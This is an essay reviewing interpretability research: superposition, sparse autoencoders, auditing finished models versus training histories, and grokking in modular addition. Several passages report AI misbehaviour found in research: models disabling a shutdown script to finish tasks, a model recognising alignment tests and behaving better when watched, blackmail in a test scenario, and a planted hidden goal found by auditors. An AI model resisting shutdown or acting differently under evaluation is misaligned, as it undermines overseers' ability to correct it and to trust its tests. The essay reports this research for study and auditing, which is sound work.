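The hexagon fixes the values of three more parameters than the plain pentagon does (two weights and a bias), and each adds 1/2 to the LLC. The pentagon is what *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) calls a partial representation, in which some features overlap and others are missing, and the hexagon is a full one.

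An idealised Bayesian learner should prefer the pentagon when it has few examples and the hexagon when it has many. The free-energy formula puts the switch at about 600 examples. When researchers sampled from the learner's distribution over weights, the switch occurred between 600 and 700. This is a rare case where they could check the theory's phase transitions against exact values of the LLC.

The team then trained networks by gradient descent on 1,000 examples. They started many runs near a square arrangement to make jumps easy to see. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched the known critical points, and at each jump it fell while the estimated LLC rose. But the team never saw a run jump from the pentagon to the hexagon, although an ideal learner with 1,000 examples would favour the hexagon. They suggest that such a jump may be possible but very unlikely at any one step. They therefore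 conjecture that every jump during training corresponds to a Bayesian transition, but not the reverse. Their analysis supported the conjecture for most of the jumps they saw and was inconclusive for two.

A researcher studying the finished network can see the pentagon in the weights, but she can't tell from them whether the sixth feature is missing because it wasn't worth storing or because training got stuck. She could find out by calculating the hexagon's loss, which requires the data and the loss function but no checkpoints. In a language model, though, she would not know that a sixth feature existed.

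### Neurons shared by accident

A neuron can respond to several features for reasons other than limited room. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) explains sharing by how much capacity each feature is worth, but acknowledges that there are other causes. Lecomte and colleagues identified one, called incidental polysemanticity, which arises from the random weights with which training begins. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* summarises their proof that random initialisation makes a constant fraction of features share neurons, even when the network has more neurons than features.

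A simplified calculation shows why spare neurons don't prevent it. Suppose each feature settles in whichever neuron happened to respond to it most strongly at the start, and that this neuron is random. With n features and m neurons, the chance that a given feature shares its neuron with at least one other is

1 − (1 − 1/m)ⁿ⁻¹ ≈ 1 − e^(−n/m)

With twice as many neurons as features, about 39 per cent of features share a neuron by chance, however large the network is. With ten times as many neurons as features, about 10 per cent still do. Pressure to concentrate each feature in a single neuron, for example from regularisation, can make this sharing permanent.

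How to separate features that share neurons depends on why they share them. If the network has too few neurons, separating the features means accepting a higher loss or adding neurons. Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition from their toy networks by penalising the hidden activations, but the loss went up. They also suggested mixture-of-experts models, which contain many more neurons but use only some of them on each input. If the sharing is accidental, the network already has enough neurons, so a different initialisation or training method might separate the features without raising the loss much. Widening the layer is a poor way to do this. In the toy networks of *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), adding neurons increased the number that responded to a single feature, but the proportion of such neurons was highest with one neuron per feature.

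*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* also gives a reason to doubt that superposition can be completely eliminated. As the frequency of features varied, its networks changed smoothly from mostly single-feature neurons to mostly shared ones. Elhage and colleagues had found sharp transitions in their experiments, which gave them hope that every model might have a regime with no superposition.

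Repeated training runs could help tell the two causes apart. Accidental pairings should change with the random starting weights. Pairings caused by lack of room should be more stable because they depend on which features tend to occur together, as Elhage and colleagues found. In their networks, features that never occurred together often ended up in opposite directions. A checkpoint from before training could also help by showing whether two features already tended to activate the same neuron. A researcher with only the final weights can see that a neuron is shared but may not be able to tell why.

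She should also check that the features are unrelated. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron that appears to respond to several concepts may be responding to one word with several meanings, such as "bat". Widening the network or using a new initialisation would not change that.

### When sparse autoencoders recover features

SAEs leave the network as it is and try to separate the features afterwards. Elhage and colleagues listed this as one way to deal with superposition, but pointed out that nobody knows in advance how many features to look for. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) notes that the number of features a layer could store may grow exponentially with its dimension, whereas early SAEs had dictionaries smaller than the square of the dimension, which is about 17 million for a layer with 4,096 dimensions.

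Mathematical results on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse lists from few measurements, suggest that recovering features from activations is feasible. Shi and colleagues explain that the width must grow almost as fast as k² if a single linear map is to read back every combination of k active features. A search for the sparsest explanation of the activations can work with a width roughly proportional to k, apart from a logarithmic factor. But the search is given the feature directions, while an SAE has to learn them. An SAE also reads its features with one linear map and a simple nonlinear function, so it may miss features that a full search would find.

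SAEs can work very well when their assumptions hold. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier test on artificial data made by adding up a few known directions at a time. With enough dictionary entries and a sparsity penalty in the right range, the SAE recovered those directions almost perfectly. It did worse outside that range, and in a real model the true directions are unknown, so researchers can't use them to find the right range.

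The penalty can also favour the wrong features. Suppose a network represents A and B along perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are active with value 1. An SAE with separate entries for A and B has a penalty of 2, the sum of their activities. An entry pointing along A + B would reconstruct the same activations with an activity of √2, about 1.41. If the dictionary has room, adding this combined entry lowers the penalty without reducing accuracy, so the researcher finds three features in a network that has two.

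*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) develops a general theory of such errors, including splitting, in which an SAE divides one feature among several entries, and hedging, in which one entry mixes several features. The theory traces both errors to how often features occur together, whereas earlier work attributed them to correlation between features. Uncorrelated features can still occur together. For example, two independent features that are each active half the time occur together on a quarter of inputs. The theory also implies that both errors can arise in small dictionaries, where researchers had not expected splitting. The theory depends on a particular model of how features generate data, but most toy experiments implicitly make the same assumptions.

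An SAE's features reflect its training objective as well as the network's structure. This is one reason, besides random initialization, that SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features. A theory of how the network learned would not remove the errors that the SAE's objective introduces. Researchers need a theory of how the SAE learns, which they can test on networks that are already trained.

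### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

Heap and colleagues also found that SAEs give plausible interpretations of networks that have learned nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and made several randomised versions of each. In one, they redrew every weight at random but kept the mean and variance of each weight matrix. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings and randomised the rest. A third was the public checkpoint from before training. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

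They trained SAEs on every version and sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from examples, then used it to judge whether highlighted tokens in new examples activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed activations were often similar too.

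The features differed between the trained and randomised models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In the randomised models, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. A feature that responds to only one token is easy to explain, so it gets a high score, but researchers can infer little from it about what a network has learned.

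A random network can pass on sparse structure from its input. If the input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list and the columns of D are directions, then multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The output is a sum of the same few features along new directions, so an SAE could find those features even if W were pure noise. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs look sparser than they are, but did not settle which effect matters more.

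A related control randomises the SAE instead of the network. In a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained SAEs on several common tests. Together, these experiments show that readable explanations and good reconstructions are weak evidence that an SAE has recovered the network's features.

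Earlier SAE studies did find differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that explanation scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues accept both findings, and in their own experiments the gap was also wider for small models. They suggest that chess differs from language because a useful concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare or line up with sparse structure in the input. A random network would then pass on less meaningful structure from the input.

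Another defence of SAEs is that a random network does compute something, and an SAE may describe this simple computation correctly. The fault would then lie in the scores, which don't distinguish simple features from learned ones. Heap and colleagues take a similar position. They argue that high average scores can't establish that SAEs have found learned features in trained models, not that SAEs fail to find them. Shi and colleagues also regard SAE features as useful for detection and intervention in particular settings, but to show that a feature explains a computation, they require a stronger test, which is to change the feature and measure the effect on behaviour.

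One way to identify learned features is to use checkpoints. Ge and colleagues did this with a crosscoder, separating features present at initialisation from those that formed later. An auditor without checkpoints can still make a randomised copy of the finished model, train an SAE on it and compare the results with those from the original. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, copies with redrawn weights were a stricter control than the model at its actual initialisation, because their scores were closer to those of the trained model.

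## The case for interpreting finished models without their training history

Researchers who defend finished-model interpretability can accept that checkpoints are useful evidence. What they deny is that anyone needs a training history, or a theory of learning, to find out how a network works now. Their argument has five premises:

- People use the final model, so an audit has to judge that model.
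- The final weights determine how it responds to any input.
- Researchers can test an explanation by intervening on the model and checking what the explanation predicts.
- Analysts outside the developer rarely have checkpoints.
- Researchers usually have to understand a finished mechanism before they can recognise it in earlier checkpoints.

The thought experiment about two training runs with identical weights covers only the weights, and people rarely use those alone. Developers add system prompts, search tools and filters that block some requests and answers. Barez and colleagues point out that users of an open-weight model can remove the filters, and that a model trained without dangerous knowledge may still find it online. An auditor should therefore test the model with and without these additions. She needs the current software to do this, but not the training history.

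Lack of access to checkpoints is a good reason to develop methods that work without them, but it doesn't show those methods are enough. A developer that audits its own model can keep as many checkpoints as it has room for. Most of the argument therefore depends on how much interventions can establish and whether understanding starts from the finished network.

### Nanda's position in 2023

Neel Nanda gave the best-known statement of this view in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, shortly before he joined Google DeepMind. The host, Daniel Filan, asked how much of mechanistic interpretability is about the final network and how much is about training. "To a first order, it's entirely about looking at the final network," Nanda replied. He saw the core of the field as taking a single checkpoint and understanding it, even if that took a lot of time and effort.

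He expected an understanding of training to follow from this. In his work on grokking, he had tried hard to understand the network at the end of training, and the explanation of what happened during training then "just fell out". Other studies followed the same order. Olsson and colleagues knew how induction heads worked in small finished models before they looked for them during training, and Tigges and colleagues also worked out the algorithm they studied from finished models. But in the two-layer model that Wang and colleagues studied, measurements taken during training pointed to the bracket-matching heads before anyone had looked for them in the final weights.

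Nanda also made an exception for any parts of a network that were useful early in training but that a later algorithm replaced. Explaining these leftover parts might require looking at training. He knew of no concrete example but said he would be very surprised if there were none. One plausible example is the class-selective neurons that Ranadive and colleagues described in image classifiers the same year.

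He also favoured studying finished models because he thought that working out whether a particular system was doing good or bad things would reduce existential risk more than answering general questions about deep learning. He suspected that a better science of deep learning might increase the risk, because it could help companies build more powerful models. He thought research on scaling laws, which forecast a model's performance from its size, data and computing budget, may already have done so.

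This worry doesn't clearly favour one side, because studying finished models can have the same effect. Nanda mentioned that induction heads seemed to have partly inspired a new architecture built to compete with transformers. He also described several levels of success for the field, starting with a team that spends two years looking for misalignment in one system. At a higher level, a researcher could do this in a day. Higher still, developers could build interpretability measurements into training, so even his own programme would eventually lead back to how networks learn.

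### Judging methods by tasks

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. Its paper, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, proposes judging research by proxy tasks instead, which are tests on today's models that track progress towards goals researchers can't test yet. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, the proxy task could be to suppress that difference in a current model. The paper recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes and steering, and developing new ones only when those fail.

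The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, at first measuring how accurately they reconstructed activations for a given level of sparsity. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk the day after the announcement, Nanda said he had learned little from the first half of that year. Nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful. The team learned more when it tested SAEs on specific tasks. It had predicted that probes built from a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but this was mostly wrong. SAEs were good for suggesting things that nobody had thought to look for, but simpler tools did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

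Other obstacles made complete reverse engineering seem remote. Larger SAEs still leave errors. When researchers ablate one part of a network, other parts can compensate, which makes ablations hard to interpret. Models now write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so one answer may depend on thousands of sampled tokens. The team thinks networks contain some clear structure that drives their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that nobody has made much progress on.

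In one of its own investigations, the team read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem, and changed its prompt, without using its internals or training history. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that would shut it down if it asked for the next problem. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and sometimes put the problems first. When the researchers changed the prompt to say shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted even with this prompt. Google DeepMind could only speculate about why, because those models are closed.

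Pragmatic researchers use training data whenever it helps. The team has been reading transcripts from the reinforcement learning of Gemini 3 Pro, on the grounds that anything the model learned at that stage should show up there. It found some signs that the model recognised tests, along with odd expressions of frustration. Two other projects it supervised also involved training:

- Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from. The two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to correct itself. They then let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to decide when it should backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.
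- Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang fine-tuned models on data in which every example contained a misleading cue. By removing directions for the unwanted concept from the activations during fine-tuning, they could stop the model from learning it without changing the data.

The pragmatic position therefore concerns how to judge methods and doesn't restrict what evidence they may use. Google DeepMind says it would welcome a complex method based on singular learning theory if the method verifiably worked.

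### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

The pragmatic researchers' favourite example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent. The model was much better than earlier models at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

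A small team led by Jack Lindsey used steering to get around this. They took one prompt suggesting that the model was in a test and another suggesting that it was talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference between their activations while the model ran. The model then behaved badly in roughly 8 per cent of cases. SAEs, despite years of work on them, did no better than this single pair of prompts.

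Researchers needed only the final model and two short prompts to build the vector. They did not need checkpoints or an account of how the model had learned to recognise tests. The example supports the claim that researchers can make an audit more informative with very little understanding of the model and no knowledge of its training history.

The 8 per cent figure may be too low, because the steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. It may also be too high if the vector contained something related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it directly caused some of the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but considers it an important possibility to check. Lindsey's team also found several vectors that stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more likely to resort to blackmail in a test scenario. The model's statements about being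 tested are therefore a poor measure of whether the steering has worked.

The intervention also couldn't show why the model had become so good at recognising tests. Google DeepMind has looked in the Gemini transcripts for an answer to the same question about its own models, and a natural next step is to check whether training rewarded this behaviour. An auditor who only wants a more realistic misalignment rate doesn't need that answer, but a developer who wants the next model to behave the same way in and out of tests probably does.

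### A hidden goal and the documents that planted it

Marks and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, then asked teams of auditors who didn't know the goal to find it. The teams used different techniques, so the researchers could also compare methods. Google DeepMind cites the study as proof that a proxy task can measure understanding, since a team succeeds by working out the model's goal.

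The game is weaker evidence for studying finished models without their history, because auditors also had access to training data. According to Google DeepMind, a small fraction of the documents in the auditors' dataset had planted the goal, and these were obviously suspicious. Some solutions were therefore elaborate ways of searching for documents with a certain meaning. Google DeepMind still considers the work a real contribution, but thinks it very unclear whether this approach would find a goal that nobody had planted.

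A team that finds the goal by searching those documents has done part of a training audit. Its success shows that training data can be very useful when some of the data explicitly describe the behaviour. It doesn't show that the final weights would have been enough. It also doesn't show that auditors need checkpoints or a theory of learning, because reading a suspicious document requires neither. If a goal arose gradually from the rewards in reinforcement learning, there might be no such document to find.

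### Full reverse engineering and sparse models

Other researchers still want to understand networks completely. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, compares behavioural experiments to debugging by printing a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal many wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future AI to look very different from current models. Someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to predict when it will stop working.

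Gao thinks researchers can measure progress towards this goal. They can replace a feature's activations with values predicted from its written explanation, or replace everything that an explanation of a circuit treats as irrelevant, and check whether the model still performs as well. He admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures proposed, so researchers have to start with weaker measures.

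His main evidence is a project that changes how models are trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, gradually keeping fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which made the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

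They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still did well when they fixed the rest of the model at its average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuit was necessary for the task. The circuit for closing strings had nine connections.

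Another circuit determines whether a list of numbers ends with one closing bracket or two. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. A second head predicts two closing brackets if this average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens only 0.05, so a long nested list can look like a flat one. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the premise about interventions, because they predicted the error from an explanation of a finished network, and nobody had used the error to construct that explanation.

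Gao and colleagues needed the idea that limiting a model's connections would make it learn simpler circuits, but they didn't need to follow the circuits as they formed. The ambitious version of finished-model interpretability can therefore depend on a deliberate choice of training method, even if the analysis starts only after training ends. For the same reason, an auditor can't apply their method directly to a model that somebody else has already trained.

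Gao and colleagues have a preliminary way around this. They train a sparse model to serve as a readable stand-in for an existing ordinary model, together with maps that translate between the two models' activations. Barez and colleagues warn that a stand-in can produce the same outputs by a different algorithm, so an auditor who finds no circuit for deception in it can't conclude that the original has none. Sparse models are also extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult.

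### How much of a sparse model people can read

A circuit explains how a model does one task, but a weight in that circuit may do something else on other inputs. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single weight has one describable use across all the text a model was trained on. They set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then used those places to write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark".

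To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and calculated

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L₀) / (L_removed − L₀)

where L₀ is the loss of the intact model, L_removed the loss without the weight, and L_rule the loss with the weight restored only where the rule applies. Suppose these are 2.000, 2.010 and 2.002. The recovery is then 0.8, so the rule accounts for most of the weight's effect. They also restored the weight only where the rule did not apply, which should recover almost nothing. A rule passed if the first number was at least 0.75 and the second at most 0.25, and if it applied to no more than half of all tokens. The last condition excludes rules that are almost always true.

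Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled nonzero weights from one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, and 37 per cent passed on the text used to write the rules. When a rule had to hold up reliably on ten samples of new text, 15 per cent passed. For a small Pythia model, the share fell from 12 per cent to 0.4 per cent. A fairer comparison used two models with the same architecture, and 9.6 per cent passed in the sparse model and 1.5 per cent in the ordinary one.

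Sparse training made individual weights much easier to describe, but even in the best model, about 85 per cent of the nonzero weights had no reliable short description. Some of those weights may make sense only in groups. Knowing when a weight matters also doesn't explain what it does in those cases. Full understanding is still a long way off, even for a small model that researchers designed to be readable.

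### Objections to relying on the finished model

A proxy task can stop tracking the goal it stands for. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss real strategic deception. To guard against this, the team keeps trying to break its own tests, tries them on different data and replaces those that no longer track the goal. This is sensible but incomplete, because the goal usually concerns future models, and researchers can't directly check whether a test on today's models still tracks it.

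A related worry is that an interpretability signal may stop working once people rely on it. One commenter on Gao's essay argued that training models against such a signal puts pressure on them to hide what it detects. The commenter expected ambitious methods to resist this better, because developers could use them to find and fix the cause of a problem. Barez and colleagues similarly rate robustness to deception as high for ambitious interpretability, medium for pragmatic interpretability, and unknown for the approaches that study training.

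Another objection is that a causal effect is not a full explanation. Barez and colleagues describe research on small networks that had learned group operations, a family of mathematical operations that includes modular addition. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation of the algorithm these networks used in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another, and Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. All three groups had studied the networks carefully. Defenders of finished-model interpretability can reply that evidence from training checkpoints is also limited, and that explanations based on it are just as open to revision.

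The objection is more serious when an auditor wants to show that something is absent. Barez and colleagues imagine an auditor reporting that a model has no deception circuit after analysing only 30 per cent of its computations. They recommend that auditors say exactly what they examined. Another commenter on Gao's essay doubted that the ambitious approach could solve this problem. The commenter wrote that to be certain of an answer about a model, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in it, and no person can hold that much detail in mind. If researchers settle for reasonably good arguments instead, it is unclear how they differ from pragmatists. Checkpoints might help an auditor decide where to look first, but they wouldn't remove this difficulty.

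Methods that succeed on planted behaviours may fail on faults that arise by themselves, and there is evidence that planted ones are unusually easy to find. Google DeepMind partly accepts this objection. It doesn't count purpose-built model organisms among the settings most likely to teach researchers something useful, because their quirks may not generalise, though it thinks good projects can still use them. The Sonnet 4.5 case is stronger evidence because nobody had trained the model to recognise tests for the sake of an experiment.

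The broadest objection is that judging research by its expected usefulness discourages discoveries. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had invented them. A science of how networks learn might be valuable in similarly unpredictable ways. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should pursue basic science out of curiosity, but thinks too many already do and prefers work that becomes useful within about ten years. It also concedes that a more fundamental science of deep learning looks more attractive to anyone who expects future AI systems to be very different from today's language models.

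## Results that passed between the study of finished models and the study of learning

People who study finished models and people who study learning have most often used each other's results in work on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where three hours after ten is one. Small networks first memorise the training examples while getting almost every other sum wrong. Only thousands of training steps later, with no change in the data, do they begin to get the other sums right. Power and colleagues reported this delayed generalisation in 2022 and called it grokking.

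### An algorithm read from the final weights

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network soon got all of these right, but took about 10,000 steps to get nearly all of the others right. From its final weights, they worked out an algorithm with three steps:

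- The network turns each number a into cos(θa) and sin(θa), where θ = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is called the frequency. This arranges the 113 numbers around a circle.
- It multiplies these values together, using identities such as cos(θ(a + b)) = cos θa cos θb − sin θa sin θb. On the circle, this adds the two angles.
- It gives each possible answer c the score cos(θ(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others.

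With only one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. If k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores about 0.998. If k = 14, an answer that is off by eight scores just as well, because 14 × 8 is 112, just short of a full turn. Probabilities depend exponentially on scores, so to make the right answer ten times as likely as this wrong one, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 1,500, which would take large weights.

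A second frequency, k = 35, gives the answer that is off by eight a score of −0.990, which brings its total to about 0.01, compared with 2 for the right answer. The answer that is off by sixteen still totals about 1.96 from the two frequencies, but adding a third, k = 52, lowers its total to about 1.3, compared with 3 for the right answer. The trained network used these three frequencies and two more, 41 and 42. Four other runs with different random starts each used three or four frequencies, which varied from run to run.

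Nanda and colleagues checked this account by ablation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except them lowered it by 70 per cent. When they removed the ten directions in the activations that carry the five cosines and five sines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from random guessing.

### Tracking the algorithm through earlier checkpoints

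Nanda and colleagues then used the algorithm to study how the network had learned. They defined two progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly before a sudden improvement in performance and are causally connected to it. Barak and colleagues had introduced the idea in 2022, in work on the theory of learning. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, and it falls as the algorithm forms. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those frequencies are removed, and it rises as the network comes to depend on them.

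These measures divided training into three periods. For the first 1,400 steps, the network memorised its examples without using the five frequencies. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, it was building the algorithm, so excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, but the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Between steps 9,400 and 14,000, it discarded most of what it had memorised, and performance on new sums suddenly improved. *A Toy Model of Universality*, a later study of similar networks published in 2023, attributes the delay to noise from the memorised solution drowning out the general one until the general one can compete.

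Researchers had to analyze the finished network to define the measures, because the measures depend on which frequencies it ended up using. Nanda and colleagues mention a variant that removes each of the 56 possible frequencies in turn and takes the largest effect. A researcher could compute this variant during a new run before knowing the outcome, but would still have to know that such networks use waves. Measuring the total size of the weights requires no such knowledge. Changes in that size also marked the later two periods, but they couldn't show what was forming.

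Researchers didn't need knowledge of training to find the algorithm. The checkpoints showed that the network had learned it gradually, although it had appeared to learn it suddenly. No one could forecast the improvement from the checkpoints, and Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when such a transition will happen.

### Why the network gives up its memorised answers

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) asked why a network keeps changing after it reaches perfect training accuracy. Their answer depends on weight decay, the penalty on large weights. They call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores with small weights. A network can lower its total loss by shifting from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one, even when both are correct on every training example. In their account, grokking happens when the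 general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but is learned more slowly.

The size of the dataset determines whether a memorising circuit or a general one is more efficient. The memorising circuit needs more weight for every extra example, while the general one already gives the right answer. If memorising needs 0.02 units of squared weight per example and the general circuit needs 20 units in total, memorising uses less squared weight below 1,000 examples and more above. Changing the strength of the weight penalty scales the penalty on both circuits equally, so it doesn't change this critical size.

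Varma and colleagues tested four predictions on addition modulo 113:

- **Efficiency.** Networks that could only memorise, because their training labels were random, needed larger weights as the dataset grew. Networks that used the general circuit did not.
- **Ungrokking.** They took networks that had learned to add and trained them further on a small part of the same data. Below a critical size, accuracy on other sums fell to almost zero.
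- **Weight decay.** The critical size was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried.
- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, a network might settle on a mixture of the two circuits and so improve only partway. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did this. The theory allowed for this result but didn't strictly require it.

Ungrokking is the most surprising of these, because the further training added no new or conflicting examples. Testing a network that adds perfectly would not reveal that more training on a few hundred correct sums could destroy the ability, so an audit's findings may not hold after further training. An auditor who knew the theory could check for this by training a copy of the finished model, without its old checkpoints.

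The theory drew on earlier evidence that a general circuit exists and that it keeps growing long after training accuracy is perfect. Varma and colleagues also used the trigonometric algorithm in the efficiency test, to check that over 95 per cent of a network's output came from the general circuit. But the idea of two competing circuits doesn't depend on that algorithm. Their simulation replaced both circuits with lookup tables, and the ungrokking tests measured only accuracy. They could have proposed the theory without the reverse engineering, though two of its three main assumptions would then have had much less support.

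The explanation is incomplete, since other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may have a similar preference. They also don't explain why the general circuit is slower to learn. A language model has many circuits that each contribute something different, so it may not have two distinct groups competing to do the same job.

### Clock and pizza

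*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that networks do not always learn modular addition in the way that Nanda and colleagues had found. The paper called the known algorithm the clock and identified another, the pizza, in networks whose attention was fixed to treat both numbers equally. Attention allows a transformer to multiply the two inputs, and the pizza algorithm does not use this multiplication.

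Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers on a circle. The pizza then averages the two points, which gives

cos(θ(a − b)/2) × (cos(θ(a + b)/2), sin(θ(a + b)/2))

The average points along half the angle of a + b, or in the opposite direction if the first factor is negative. Taking absolute values removes this ambiguity, and ReLU neurons can do that easily. The network also uses the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t to get from half the angle to the whole angle. The final score for c is

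|cos(θ(a − b)/2)| cos(θ(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first lowers the network's confidence when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. A network with several circles can still add such pairs correctly, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. In one pizza network, a single circle gave the right answer for only 32.8 per cent of sums, but the whole network got every sum right.

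An observer can tell the two algorithms apart without checkpoints or even the weights. Both networks were 100 per cent accurate, but confidence in the right answer depended strongly on a − b in the pizza network and mostly didn't in the clock network. Anyone who could see the output scores could measure this difference. With the weights, Zhong and colleagues could also compare how the scores respond to small changes in each of the two inputs, which the pizza network treats symmetrically and the clock network doesn't.

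The main result for the study of learning was a map of which training settings lead to which algorithm. The team trained networks with anywhere from none to all of the normal attention and classified the finished networks. The algorithm shifted from pizza to clock as attention increased, and wider networks needed more attention for the shift to occur. Only about a third of the successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles. Some of the others arranged them along a line or a more complicated curve, and the team left most of these unexplained.

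Their pizza network may also contain an example of the leftover parts that Nanda expected to exist. Besides its three main circles, it had three companion circles that worked best where the main ones failed. The companions alone got only 16.7 per cent of sums right and had little effect on the final answers. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the companions helped early in training and that weight decay later removed most of their influence. This conjecture is a good test of the claim that such explanations need checkpoints, because it was inferred from the finished network. It would have direct support if the companions did more at earlier checkpoints than at the end.

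### Deriving the waves from the training objective

Many sets of weights can do modular addition without using waves. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, explained why training should prefer the ones that do. They studied a network with one hidden layer, in which each neuron adds

(uₐ + v_b)² r_c

to the score for answer c. Here u, v and r are lists of weights with one entry for each number. Expanding the square produces the term 2uₐv_b, which supplies the multiplication that the clock needs.

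A network's margin is the gap between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer, for the input where this gap is smallest. Larger weights raise every score, so margins are compared between networks whose weights have the same total size. An existing theorem showed that, if the penalty on weights is very weak, the network with the lowest total loss also has the largest possible margin. Morwani and colleagues proved that, in a sufficiently wide network of this kind trained on all the pairs, the largest margin requires each neuron to use a single frequency and the network as a whole to use every frequency.

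The first result comes from how a neuron contributes to the margin. Each of the neuron's three lists of weights contains a wave of some strength at each frequency. When the waves are timed as well as possible, the neuron's average contribution is proportional to the product of the three strengths, added up over frequencies. The size limit applies to the sum of the squared strengths. If that sum is 1 and all of it goes to one frequency, each squared strength can be 1/3, and the product is 0.19. If it is divided equally between two frequencies, each squared strength can be 1/6, and the two products add up to only 0.14.

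The network needs all the frequencies because each one alone gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. For modulus 113, the frequency k = 14 does this for the answer that is off by eight. Adding up the 56 cosines with equal weight gives the right answer a score of 56 and every wrong answer exactly −0.5.

Morwani and colleagues started from the waves that other researchers had found in finished networks, but their proof derives the waves from the guess that all inputs and all wrong answers count equally. A theorist could therefore have found the result without any reverse engineering, but would have had less reason to look for it.

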